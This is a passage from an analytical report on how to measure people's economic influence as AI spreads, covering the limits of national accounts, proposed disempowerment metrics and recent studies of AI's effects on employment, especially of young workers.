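The labor share and most of the tracker's indicators come from the national accounts, which capture AI poorly. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect conventional statistics to show a transformation only after long delays. They compare AI with steam. If statisticians had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, the tables would have shown more steam engines bought and more cotton sold, but not the rise of the factory. To see that, statisticians would have had to count factories and the textile workers living in towns.

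National accounts miss most of the value of free services, which can make the labor share fall by less than one would expect. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service, and the accounts record little of what the others received. Suppose translators in the town lose the $2.8 million they earn from private customers, who all switch to AI. If the customers pay a local company the same amount for the AI, wages are $30.8 million out of $56 million in output, or 55 percent. If the AI is free, output also falls by $2.8 million, and the share is 30.8 ÷ 53.2, or 57.9 percent, until the customers spend their savings on something else. The share is also 57.9 percent if they pay a company abroad.

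Firms' use of AI is hard to trace too. Statistical agencies group purchases of AI services with other software, and most surveys record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends on it. Coyle and Poquiz describe a newsroom where AI drafts routine articles and a few editors check them. The statistics would show fewer people in the occupation "journalists and newspaper editors", but not that the remaining jobs had changed. When a firm uses AI to save fuel or reduce paperwork, the gain appears in total factor productivity, a residual that combines everything the measured inputs don't account for.

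Quality improvements are a familiar problem in measuring real output. If an AI-assisted diagnosis is more accurate and costs the same, real output has grown, but price indices will probably miss it. The tracker's productivity indicators could therefore stay neutral for longer than they should. This error does not affect the labor share, because wages and output are both measured in current dollars and no price index is needed.

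Labor's share is more vulnerable to changes in definitions. The 2025 revision of the international accounting standard makes AI a separate type of software and recommends recording data as an asset, valued at what it cost to produce. The wages of the people who produce the data are already in the numerator, so the change adds only to the denominator. If it raised recorded output by 1 percent, a labor share of 52.7 percent would fall to 52.2 percent. As with the population controls of January 2026, analysts would need the old and new series side by side to avoid mistaking the revision for a loss of work.

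Coyle and Poquiz want agencies to collect records of firms' purchases of AI services, and to ask workers which tasks they do, how long the tasks take and which technologies they use. In the newsroom, the answers would show that editors spend their day checking machine-written drafts. Coyle and Poquiz also recommend tracking electricity output, which is easy to measure and rises with AI use, although it can't show whether AI is replacing anyone.

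## Which measures show people's economic influence beyond their jobs?

Besides earning pay, people influence an economy by spending money, paying taxes, owning shares and making decisions at work. They may keep some of this influence after losing a job, or lose most of it while still earning a secure salary because software now makes the decisions they sign. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three further economic metrics: the share of corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely heavily on AI and industries centered on people.

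No official series covers any of the three. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) collected international data on AI investment and adoption, robots and electricity use, but found no global data on how much firms delegate to AI.

### Decisions, spending and wealth

Statisticians would need to define a decision before they could count decisions. Suppose that in one month an AI system at a bank approves or rejects 10,000 loans, and the board meets once to set the lending policy. If each approval, rejection and policy counts as one decision, the AI makes 99.99 percent of the decisions, even though the board could stop all lending at any time.

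Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the think tank RAND, look instead at who has the power to decide. They call a group decisive if it can settle the outcome, and they propose tracking the smallest such groups: how many there are, how large they are and who belongs to them. If a five-member credit committee decides by majority, any three members are enough, so there are ten smallest groups:

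| Committee | Groups of three with only people | Mixed groups | Groups of three with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The third replacement matters most because after it, the AI systems can approve a loan without any person, but the people can't approve one without an AI system. In a simple count of seats, it would look the same as the other replacements.

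Counting formal votes captures only part of people's influence. If an AI system chooses which applications reach the committee, five people may still hold all the votes but never see the applications they would have approved. Moon and Boudreaux list this kind of agenda control as a separate way for people to lose influence. A count of human votes also includes members who always vote as the software recommends.

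Spending by software without human approval is easier to add up because it is in dollars, but a high total wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost influence. Supermarkets' ordering software has bought milk within preset limits for years, and few people would say this disempowers the store manager. It would be more useful to know how much an AI system may spend before a person has to approve it, and who can change that limit.

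Wealth is the easiest of the three to observe, at least for listed companies, but probably the hardest to interpret. If investors start to expect higher future profits from chip makers, wealth in AI-heavy industries jumps even though no firm has replaced any workers. People also own those companies. A nurse whose pension fund holds AI shares works in a human-centered industry but also gains from AI-heavy ones.

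### Using AI without losing power

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues more generally that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. For example, even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in an important sense. One programmer might use AI to build and sell an accounting program she could never have written alone, while another's employer might have AI write everything and keep him on to click "approve". Measuring how much code AI writes wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

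AI's influence can grow while people's grows too. This objection applies to public trackers such as *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. It applies less strongly to the metric on corporate decisions, which at least covers decisions people have stopped making, but the bank's board may have gained influence by handing routine loan decisions to AI.

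The post recommends supplementing these metrics with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector. It also suggests three signs of disempowerment. People may become less able to predict what a system will do, say they have lost power, or approve AI decisions without really checking them.

A test of prediction could have a loan officer guess the AI's decisions on 100 applications. If the AI approves 90 percent of applications, she could get about 90 right by always guessing "approve", so only accuracy above that baseline shows understanding. Another limit, acknowledged in the post, is that people may be able to predict decisions without controlling them, as a prisoner may know the guards' routine perfectly but be unable to change it.

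Self-reports have a different weakness, which is that people may answer more positively right after using AI than they would six months later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for potential disempowerment, meaning that the conversation might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got higher ratings than average. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it. Most of the problems arose in areas such as relationships and health, so this is indirect evidence about work.

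Rubber-stamping is the easiest of the three signs to test. An employer or regulator can plant bad decisions in a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer flags. The test should also count how many sound decisions the reviewer flags. A reviewer who flags 30 of 100 bad decisions is close to guessing if they also flag 28 of 100 sound ones, but if they flag only one sound decision, they are detecting some of the bad ones.

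Gondauri and Batiashvili suggest recording how often people override AI systems, but a low override rate could mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody is paying attention. Testers can tell which by planting errors and checking whether people catch them. A commenter on the forum post warns that such tests mostly cover the failures testers expect. They also miss institutional problems, such as a reviewer who spots an error but says nothing for fear of liability.

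These tests cover only people who still work with the AI. If an insurer dismisses its careless reviewers and keeps the attentive ones, the average score rises even though fewer people have any say over claims. The same composition effect distorts average pay.

### Candidates that cover more of the economy

Five other indicators would look at people's influence as consumers, taxpayers, recipients of benefits and workers:

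| Indicator | Definition | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | household spending ÷ GDP | about 67 percent |
| Public revenue from work | payroll taxes and income tax on pay ÷ all public revenue | no exact series |
| Living mainly on transfers | adults who get more than half their income from government payments ÷ all adults | no regular series for all adults |
| Workers' leverage | quits, strikes and the extra pay from changing jobs | quits rate of 2.1 percent in October 2026 |
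| Payroll against AI spending | payroll ÷ (payroll + spending on AI services) | no official series |

### Household consumption

Household consumption's share of GDP is meant to show people's influence as customers, but it moved in the opposite direction from employment during the Depression and the Second World War. According to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, the American share rose from 74 percent in 1929 to 81.8 percent in 1932, when roughly a quarter of the labor force had no work. It was only about 53 percent in 1942, when factories were hiring for the war. The share rose in the Depression because investment collapsed even faster than consumption, and it fell in wartime because the government was buying so much.

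Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Economy* (2026), an investment commentary, puts household spending at about 67 percent of GDP since 2001, with no visible change in the past few years of AI. Labor's share of income fell over that period, so households must have paid for some of their spending from other sources, such as profits and benefits, or by saving less.

A construction boom can also lower consumption's share of GDP without harming anyone. Suppose GDP is 100 and households buy 67. If firms then build data centers worth 10 from domestic parts, the share drops to 67 ÷ 110, or 61 percent, although households buy as much as before. If firms import 6 of the 10, GDP rises only to 104 and the share is 64 percent. Something like this may be happening now. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists investment first among the contributors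 to annualized growth of 4.3 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) links the latest upward revision partly to the AI buildout. Earlier in the year, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reported an estimate by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics that equipment investment would have been shrinking without AI.

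People eventually use much of what those data centers produce, so a few years of heavy investment are poor evidence that the economy has stopped serving households. A decades-long fall in the share would be more worrying.

It also matters who does the consuming. Fortune (2026) describes a note in which the economist Mark Zandi found that spending by the richest fifth of households rose by 4 percent after inflation in the year to early 2026, while spending by everyone else did not rise. Suppose each group accounts for half of consumption, and everything in the economy except the bottom 80 percent's spending grows by 4 percent a year for a decade. Total consumption would slip from 67 to 63 percent of GDP, but the bottom 80 percent's consumption would drop from 33.5 to 25 percent of GDP. The bottom 80 percent's share is a better sign of how much ordinary households steer production.

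### Who pays for the government

The share of public revenue that comes from work would indicate how much a government still depends on its taxpayers. According to the Treasury's accounts, payroll taxes supplied about 35 percent of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, and the individual income tax supplied about 49 percent. The income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains, but if two-thirds of it came from pay, work would account for about 68 percent of federal revenue. State and local governments rely more on sales and property taxes, and people pay much of the sales tax out of their wages, so any exact figure depends on which taxes one traces back to wages.

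Tax rates can hide a loss of work. Suppose national income stays at 100, and the government takes 30 percent of pay and 15 percent of capital income:

| Labor's share of income | Revenue from pay | Revenue from capital | Total revenue | Share of revenue from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 67 percent |
| 30 percent | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 46 percent |

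Labor's share has halved by the last row, yet work still supplies nearly half of revenue because the government taxes capital lightly. The government is also short of money, which gives it a strong reason to get people back into jobs. If it raised the tax on capital income to 30 percent, total revenue would be 30 and work would supply only 30 percent of it. That is closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but the final drop from 46 to 30 percent comes from a change in tax law, not in production. Anyone using this indicator should therefore also calculate it at fixed tax rates.

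### Living on transfers

The share of adults who get most of their income from the government would rise if displaced workers moved onto benefits. In the United States, government transfers made up about 18 percent of personal income in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many people depend on them. BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) attributes that month's rise in personal income mainly to government benefits, pay and income from assets.

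A 1994 law requires the Department of Health and Human Services to report on people in families that get more than half their income from cash welfare, food stamps and Supplemental Security Income, a payment to poor people who are old or disabled. This measure doesn't count Social Security or disability insurance, which many displaced American workers have turned to.

Even a complete count of adults living on transfers would miss many people without work. If 20 of the 60 people who lost jobs in the imaginary town go on benefits, 25 depend on relatives and 15 live on savings, the share of adults living on transfers rises by 2 points while the employment-population ratio falls by 6. The count would also miss the graduate who never applied for a job if he lives with his parents and receives nothing from the state. In an aging population, the share can overstate the decline in people's economic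 relevance, because it rises with the number of pensioners even if employers need workers as much as ever. Statisticians could reduce this error by limiting the measure to people aged 25 to 54. But if a government introduced a guaranteed income of $12,000 a year, everyone with less than $12,000 from other sources would count as living on transfers from the first day, even if no one had lost any work.

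### Workers' leverage

People whose work is in demand can threaten to leave. The closest official measure of that threat is the quits rate, the number of people who voluntarily leave jobs in a month divided by all payroll jobs. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports a quits rate of 2.1 percent for October 2026, slightly lower than in September. The job openings rate rose to 4.6 percent that month, its highest since May 2024, but the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent. Although employers were advertising more jobs, workers don't seem to have felt any more confident.

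The pay gain from changing jobs is another sign. *A dismal job market means Americans are stuck with only one option* (Pringle, 2026) cites data from the payroll company ADP showing that in November, pay was up 4.8 percent over the year for people who had changed jobs and 3 percent for those who had stayed. Consumer prices were 3.8 percent higher in October than a year earlier, so stayers lost purchasing power and movers gained about 1 percent. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, told Pringle that workers usually change jobs to keep up with prices, but with so little hiring they were working longer hours instead.

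The pay premium for changing jobs can rise even as workers' leverage falls. For example, 30 of 1,000 workers might change jobs in a good year and get raises 6 percentage points larger than those of workers who stay. In a bad year, only the 10 with the best offers might move, with raises 8 points larger. Multiplying the premium by the share of workers who move gives a more sensible comparison, with 0.18 points per worker in the good year and 0.08 in the bad one.

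The number of workers on strike varies too much from year to year to show a slow trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 459,000 workers in large stoppages in 2023 and 272,000 in 2024. Strike counts are also an unreliable measure of workers' power, since a powerful union may never have to strike and a weak one may strike and lose. Output during a strike would be a more revealing measure. If an insurer's clerks walk out and it still settles 900 of its usual 1,000 claims a day, it depends little on them. Nobody publishes such figures, though a regulator could probably collect them for hospitals, ports and banks.

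Quits, strikes and pay premiums also fall in ordinary downturns that have nothing to do with automation. And they cover only people with jobs, so they leave out someone like a typist who has stopped looking for work.

### Payroll against spending on AI

It might seem natural to compare what firms pay people with what they pay for AI. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines "human economic power" in this way:

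human economic power = (human wage × human labor) ÷ (human wage × human labor + AI wage × AI labor)

An AI system's "wage" is in practice the price of its services. If that price falls fast enough, AI's share of spending shrinks while firms come to depend on it more. Take an insurer that settles 100,000 claims a year, and whose clerks cost $50 per claim:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled by clerks | 80,000 | 30,000 |
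| Claims settled by AI | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Price of AI per claim | $10 | $0.50 |
| Payroll | $4.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Spending on AI | $200,000 | $35,000 |
| AI's share of the two costs | 4.8 percent | 2.3 percent |
| AI's share of claims | 20 percent | 70 percent |

The clerks have lost more than half of their work, yet "human economic power" has risen from 95 to 98 percent because AI's share of spending fell. That share falls whenever AI's price drops by a larger factor than its use grows relative to payroll. Here the price fell by a factor of 20. AI settled 3.5 times as many claims and payroll fell to 0.375 of its old level, so AI use relative to payroll grew by a factor of only 9.3.

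Stiefenhofer's own model is also sensitive to the wage it assumes for AI. In it, human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, and AI's wage approaches some long-run level. If the rate of decline is 5 and AI does half of all work, human economic power is 8 percent when AI's long-run wage equals the original human wage, and 90 percent when it is a hundredth of that. Stiefenhofer derives the collapse of human power from the first assumption, but elsewhere expects AI's wage to approach zero, which would keep measured human power high until almost no human work was left.

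One correction is to value AI's work at what people would have charged for it. At $50 a claim, AI's share in the insurer is correctly measured as 20 percent in the first year and 70 percent in the fifth. This works for claims, which somebody had to settle anyway, but not for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If AI also writes a summary of every phone call, and each would have cost $20 for a person to write, the correction adds a large sum for summaries that the insurer would have done without. Firms would also have to report quantities and tasks, not just spending.

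### Does income without work preserve influence?

Suppose nobody works in either of two towns, and every adult receives $40,000 a year. In one town, the residents own the AI company that produces everything and elect its directors. In the other, a distant government owns the company and sends out the money. Payroll is zero in both towns, and household consumption could be identical. Only the transfer indicator differs between them, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how much that difference matters.

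Kulveit and colleagues think people in such towns could lose both relevance and influence. Their point about the leverage that state payments create applies to Granttown. For Sharetown, one of the paper's coauthors, David Duvenaud, offered a historical parallel in an interview with the podcast host Wilbin. Kings once owned everything and held absolute power, but many ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act and a small part of the surplus. Owning something on paper is worth only as much as the people (or machines) who run and defend it will allow. The parallel supports the idea that being needed matters, since kings had to bargain with the soldiers, taxpayers and officials they depended on. But the decline took centuries, and some royal families are still very rich.

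On a more optimistic view, the residents lose relevance but keep their influence. A customer's $5 buys the same goods whether it came from wages or dividends, and shareholders can replace directors who ignore them. Stiefenhofer expects human economic power to collapse, but his argument partly supports this view. He holds that power passes to whoever owns the AI, so spreading the ownership should spread the power. Public or cooperative ownership is one of his remedies. The optimistic view is strongest in Sharetown, where the law protects property and every resident has a vote. AI systems that faithfully served their owners would strengthen it further, because they could watch the directors on the residents' behalf. But small shareholders seldom use their votes, and when people own shares through a pension or an index fund, fund managers usually cast the votes for them.

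People can also be economically relevant but have little influence. Suppose the retired surgeons of Granttown could still save lives that no machine could. Their work would add to production, so they are still economically relevant. But if they have let their licenses lapse and live on a grant that the government can withdraw, they may have little say over anything for now.

Unearned income can give some workers more bargaining power. A programmer with enough savings to live on can turn down a bad job, which gives her more leverage than a colleague who needs the next paycheck to pay rent. Supporters of a basic income often make this argument. It is convincing as long as employers would raise their offer to hire her. Once software can do her work for less, turning down a job no longer gives her leverage.

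Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether anyone still needs people's work and whether anyone could take their income away. Knowing that people live comfortably doesn't answer either question. POWER, a formal measure from AI research that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, has the same problem. It averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that this fails to separate control from luck, because someone who receives large rewards whatever they do scores high without controlling anything. Residents of Granttown could score high for that reason.

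An older measure, called "empowerment", is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone with four options scores 2 bits if each leads to a different outcome, and zero if they all lead to the same one. The score doesn't depend on whether the person wants any of those outcomes. The forum post illustrates this with a remote control for the universe that has no labels on the buttons.

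Statisticians could measure people's economic influence better by asking about control as well as income. For each adult, they would record how much income comes from pay, from property and from the state, who could stop each payment, and whether the person controls the votes attached to any shares they own. In Sharetown, they would also record how often the residents had voted against the directors and won.

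## What do the data show about AI and employment so far?

Research on AI's effects has so far mostly measured employment, not who controls income or decisions. Studies usually compare occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or already does. Most studies of people who already had jobs find no clear decline in employment. But several studies find far fewer people in their early twenties in exposed jobs than expected, mainly because employers have hired fewer of them, which is consistent with non-entry.

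### People who already had jobs

In *AI and Jobs*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could perform. They found no clear sign that the most exposed workers were doing worse than others. Under some alternative measures of exposure, exposed workers had slightly higher unemployment, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag did not regard the difference as evidence of an effect of AI.

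Two other studies reached similar conclusions. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change began before AI tools were widely used. None of its measures of exposure was visibly related to changes in employment or unemployment. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) used records of what people do with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. Their measure of an occupation's exposure gives full weight to tasks people hand over to Claude and half weight to tasks they do with its help. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

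Eckhardt and Goldschlag also checked whether workers exposed to AI were leaving the labor force more often, and found no sign of it, at least until mid-2025. The other two comparisons mainly concern employment, unemployment and the mix of occupations. The exit check covers people who left the labor force after holding an exposed job, but not graduates who never applied for a job.

Other data are less uniform. Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined the household survey with the government's survey of job openings and found that rates of finding and changing jobs had fallen further for highly exposed workers than for others. In California, Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees. But Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues found in *Labor, Despite AI* that exposed workers have gained on average compared with everyone else, particularly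 in occupations where firms do their own AI research. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* says the evidence is inconclusive and that it is too early to claim harm to particular groups.

Unemployment is a weak test of displacement because people don't stay unemployed for long. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) assume that a quarter of the people who lose work become unemployed, roughly the proportion in October's flows, and that 45 percent of unemployed people find work or stop searching each month. If 1,000 people in an exposed group lose their jobs every month, the number of them who are unemployed levels off at about 560 (250 ÷ 0.45). After 20 months, 20,000 people have lost their jobs and fewer than 3 percent of them are unemployed.

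Massenkoff and McCrory roughly estimate that their comparison could detect a change of about one percentage point in the unemployment gap between exposed and other workers. On Meng and Chen's assumptions, including that a quarter of displaced workers search for a new job, employers would have to displace 1.8 percent of the exposed group every month, or 36 percent over 20 months, to produce a change that large. A quarter is probably too low for people who lose a job to AI, since many would search at first. But even if all of them searched, the group would still have to lose 9 percent of its jobs over the 20 months.

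### How large a loss could these comparisons have missed?

Comparing employment is a better test than comparing unemployment, but the results are noisy. A finding of "no clear decline" may mean that AI has eliminated no jobs, or that the data are too imprecise to show the losses. Meng and Chen asked whether the data could rule out the case in which employers respond to the time AI saves entirely by reducing employment.

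Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 reported spending 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours as a result. An hour spent with AI therefore saved about 0.36 of an hour, or 22 minutes. If employers converted all of those savings into job cuts, an occupation that spent 10 percent of its time using AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs.

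Meng and Chen then repeated the Yale Budget Lab's employment comparison with household survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in exposed occupations grew about 1.3 percent more than in other occupations, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more. Their figures imply that workers in the exposed occupations spent about 13 percentage points more of their time using AI. If employers had turned all the savings into job cuts, relative employment in these occupations would have fallen by 13 × 0.36, or about 4.6 percent. The confidence interval includes a loss of that size, so the data don't rule it out.

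In symbols, the assumption is

change in log employment = −q × D × u

where u is an occupation's exposure, D × u is the share of its work time spent using AI, and q is the proportional loss of employment per unit of AI time. If AI costs no jobs, q is 0. If all the saved time becomes lost jobs, q is 0.36. The largest q that fits the interval is about 5.0 ÷ 12.8, or 0.39. Meng and Chen did the same for a comparison by Bharat Chandar of Stanford, which contrasts the most and least exposed quarters of occupations:

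| Comparison | Largest q that the data allow | q if all saved time became lost jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab, repeated | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same, after removing the trend of 2015–2019 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, repeated | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The margins in the first two rows are thin. An earlier calculation for the second row excluded full conversion using 499 simulated samples, but it no longer did when Meng and Chen increased the number to about two million. A separate test with employer data on 686 occupations was further from excluding full conversion. Its standard error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 percent to do so.

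Full conversion would be a large loss of between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of jobs, or 2.3 to 3.6 million at October's employment level. The best estimate in the Budget Lab comparison is a small gain for exposed occupations, so the data don't show that AI has eliminated that many jobs. But the survey isn't precise enough to rule out a decline.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- time spent using AI rises in proportion to measured exposure;
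- every occupation responds to an hour of AI use in the same way;
- employment in exposed and other occupations would have moved in parallel without AI;
- people who lose exposed jobs don't raise employment in the less exposed occupations;
- the people who reported their AI use resemble those in the employment data.

The first assumption, about how steeply AI use rises with exposure, has the largest effect. If AI use rose just over 10 percent more steeply than assumed, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out full conversion. Weak evidence from 22 broad groups of occupations suggests that AI use rises only about a quarter as steeply as assumed. In that case, full conversion would lower relative employment by only about 1 percent, which is too little for the household survey to detect. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made many of their choices after seeing the results. They recommend that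 researchers collect data on AI hours by occupation.

### Denmark

According to an industry guide by Digital Applied (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use to official Danish records of jobs and pay for about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and found no significant effect on wages or hours. This evidence is stronger than the American comparisons in one respect, because it covers people who actually used AI rather than people in occupations that could. However, the study covers the tools of 2023 and 2024, which were far less capable than today's.

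A second paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), compares workplaces that encourage AI use with those that don't. Meng and Chen use it to work out how much of the saved time could have become lost jobs for young people. About 35 percentage points more of the staff use AI where employers encourage it, and users save about 3 percent of their time, so the extra saving is roughly 1 percent of all work time. The data allow young workers' share of the staff, normally about 8 percent, to be at most 0.33 points lower at these workplaces. That equals a loss of about 0.36 percent of all jobs, so at most about a third of the extra time saved can have become lost jobs for the young. (This third is a share of the time saved, so it is not comparable with the q of 0.36.)

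Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too, but the fall is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. This is evidence against the simple explanation that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring. AI could still be a cause, because managers who expect it to improve may put off hiring before anyone at their firm uses it. If they do so equally in both kinds of workplace, comparing the two won't reveal the effect.

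### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, enough to study narrow age groups within occupations. They divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

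Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. Fewer young workers left these jobs after 2022 than before, and departures fell at least as much as in other occupations. But payroll records can't show whether a 23-year-old who would once have joined a software company is now waiting tables, in graduate school or at home with her parents.

Several findings point toward AI as a cause. The gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher in this kind of use had about 10 percent less growth in young workers' employment, while using Claude as an aid had no clear relation to that growth. An explanation based only on interest rates would not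 predict this difference between the two kinds of use.

Ageing during a general hiring freeze can produce part of such a gap, even if employers treat all ages alike. Iscenko and Millet (2026) imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where hiring stops for a year and nobody loses a job. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the youngest group, aged 22 to 25, shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because people age into them as fast as others age out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also exists in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, where exposed and other occupations differ less in how much they depend on new hires.

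Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which had fully unwound by November 2022, and count the other 17 as something new. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the end of the boom would have returned relative employment exactly to its 2018–2019 level. In a companion paper, Meng and Chen found similar relative declines for young workers in exposed occupations during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when AI can't have been the cause.

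Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. Employment growth among young workers was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed occupations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. The smaller figure is better if employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as lost schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true effect could lie between the two figures, or outside them if there are other causes.

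ADP's customers are also larger firms than average. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers the whole population, it was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources show very similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where young employment grew much faster in exposed occupations than in others in the Census survey, but not in the ADP data.

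Some of the disagreement comes from another break in the population controls. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey, and an unweighted count of respondents gives a gap of 4.7 points instead of 2.2. Even so, the 19 percent can't be treated as a national figure, because young workers may have found similar jobs at smaller or newer firms outside the sample.

### Hiring in government records

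Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, avoids a selective sample by using the nearly complete Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These don't record occupations, so he ranks industries within each state by exposure to AI. After ChatGPT's release, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately in the most exposed fifth of industries. Over the next ten quarters, employment in this age group fell by 12 percent in those industries, while it stayed stable in less exposed ones.

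The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but mostly because the number of young employees, its denominator, had fallen. Someone looking only at the rate would have thought the problem was over. For example, if an industry with 100 young workers hires 10 in a quarter, its hiring rate is 10 percent. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 9, the rate is slightly higher, even though it hired fewer people.

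Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment, but they don't seem to explain the sudden drop in hiring. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, he also finds signs of earlier changes around the start of the pandemic. An immediate drop is a little puzzling if AI is the cause, because few firms can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks. Firms' expectations could have changed that fast, or technology firms that were already cutting back could have reduced hiring at the same time. Government records and payroll data both show fewer young people hired into work exposed to AI, so the decline is hard to dismiss, though it is far less certain how much of it AI caused.

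### Graduates followed into work

The Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption*, by Cody Orr, Lee Tucker and Lawrence Warren, starts from college graduates, so those without a job stay in the denominator. The economists estimate each major's exposure to AI from the occupations its graduates entered before AI tools spread. They sort majors into ten fixed groups and compare successive graduating classes.

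After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most AI-exposed tenth by major became 5 percentage points less likely to have a recorded job just after graduating, and their early earnings fell by 13 percent, both relative to graduates with less exposed majors. The employment measure in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill 2026) counts any job of any length in the quarter after graduation. Many of those who found work took jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants instead of information or professional services. These jobs explain part of the fall in earnings, but the employment measure counts them the same as any other job.

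The gap narrows in the years after graduation, and recent graduates change jobs more often, which suggests that some accept a poor job first and then move up. Neither their employment nor their earnings fully recover within the period studied, and it is too early to say whether the remaining gap will close.

Hill points out that earnings in the most exposed group were already weakening before ChatGPT. He considers it increasingly likely that AI is adding to young graduates' difficulties, but thinks the study can't show how much. The 5 points could also have other explanations. In the records, a graduate who starts a master's degree because firms aren't hiring looks the same as one who would have kept studying anyway, since neither has a job that quarter.

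The Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* reports that the share of graduates who enter the three most common occupations for their degree has changed little, even for the degrees most exposed to AI. This finding and the Census results can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because the Census paper tracks industries and pay. A programmer who joins a supermarket chain instead of a software company works in a different industry and probably earns less, but her occupation is the same.

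The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* offers weak hiring across the workforce as a simpler explanation for graduates' troubles. Slow hiring hurts first-time job seekers most because they have no job to stay in. This explains young people's difficulties well in general, but explains the differences between majors less well, unless the industries that usually hire computer science graduates cut back for industry-specific reasons, as some did after 2022.

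None of this covers young people who never went to college or left without a degree.

### 1.5 million missing jobs

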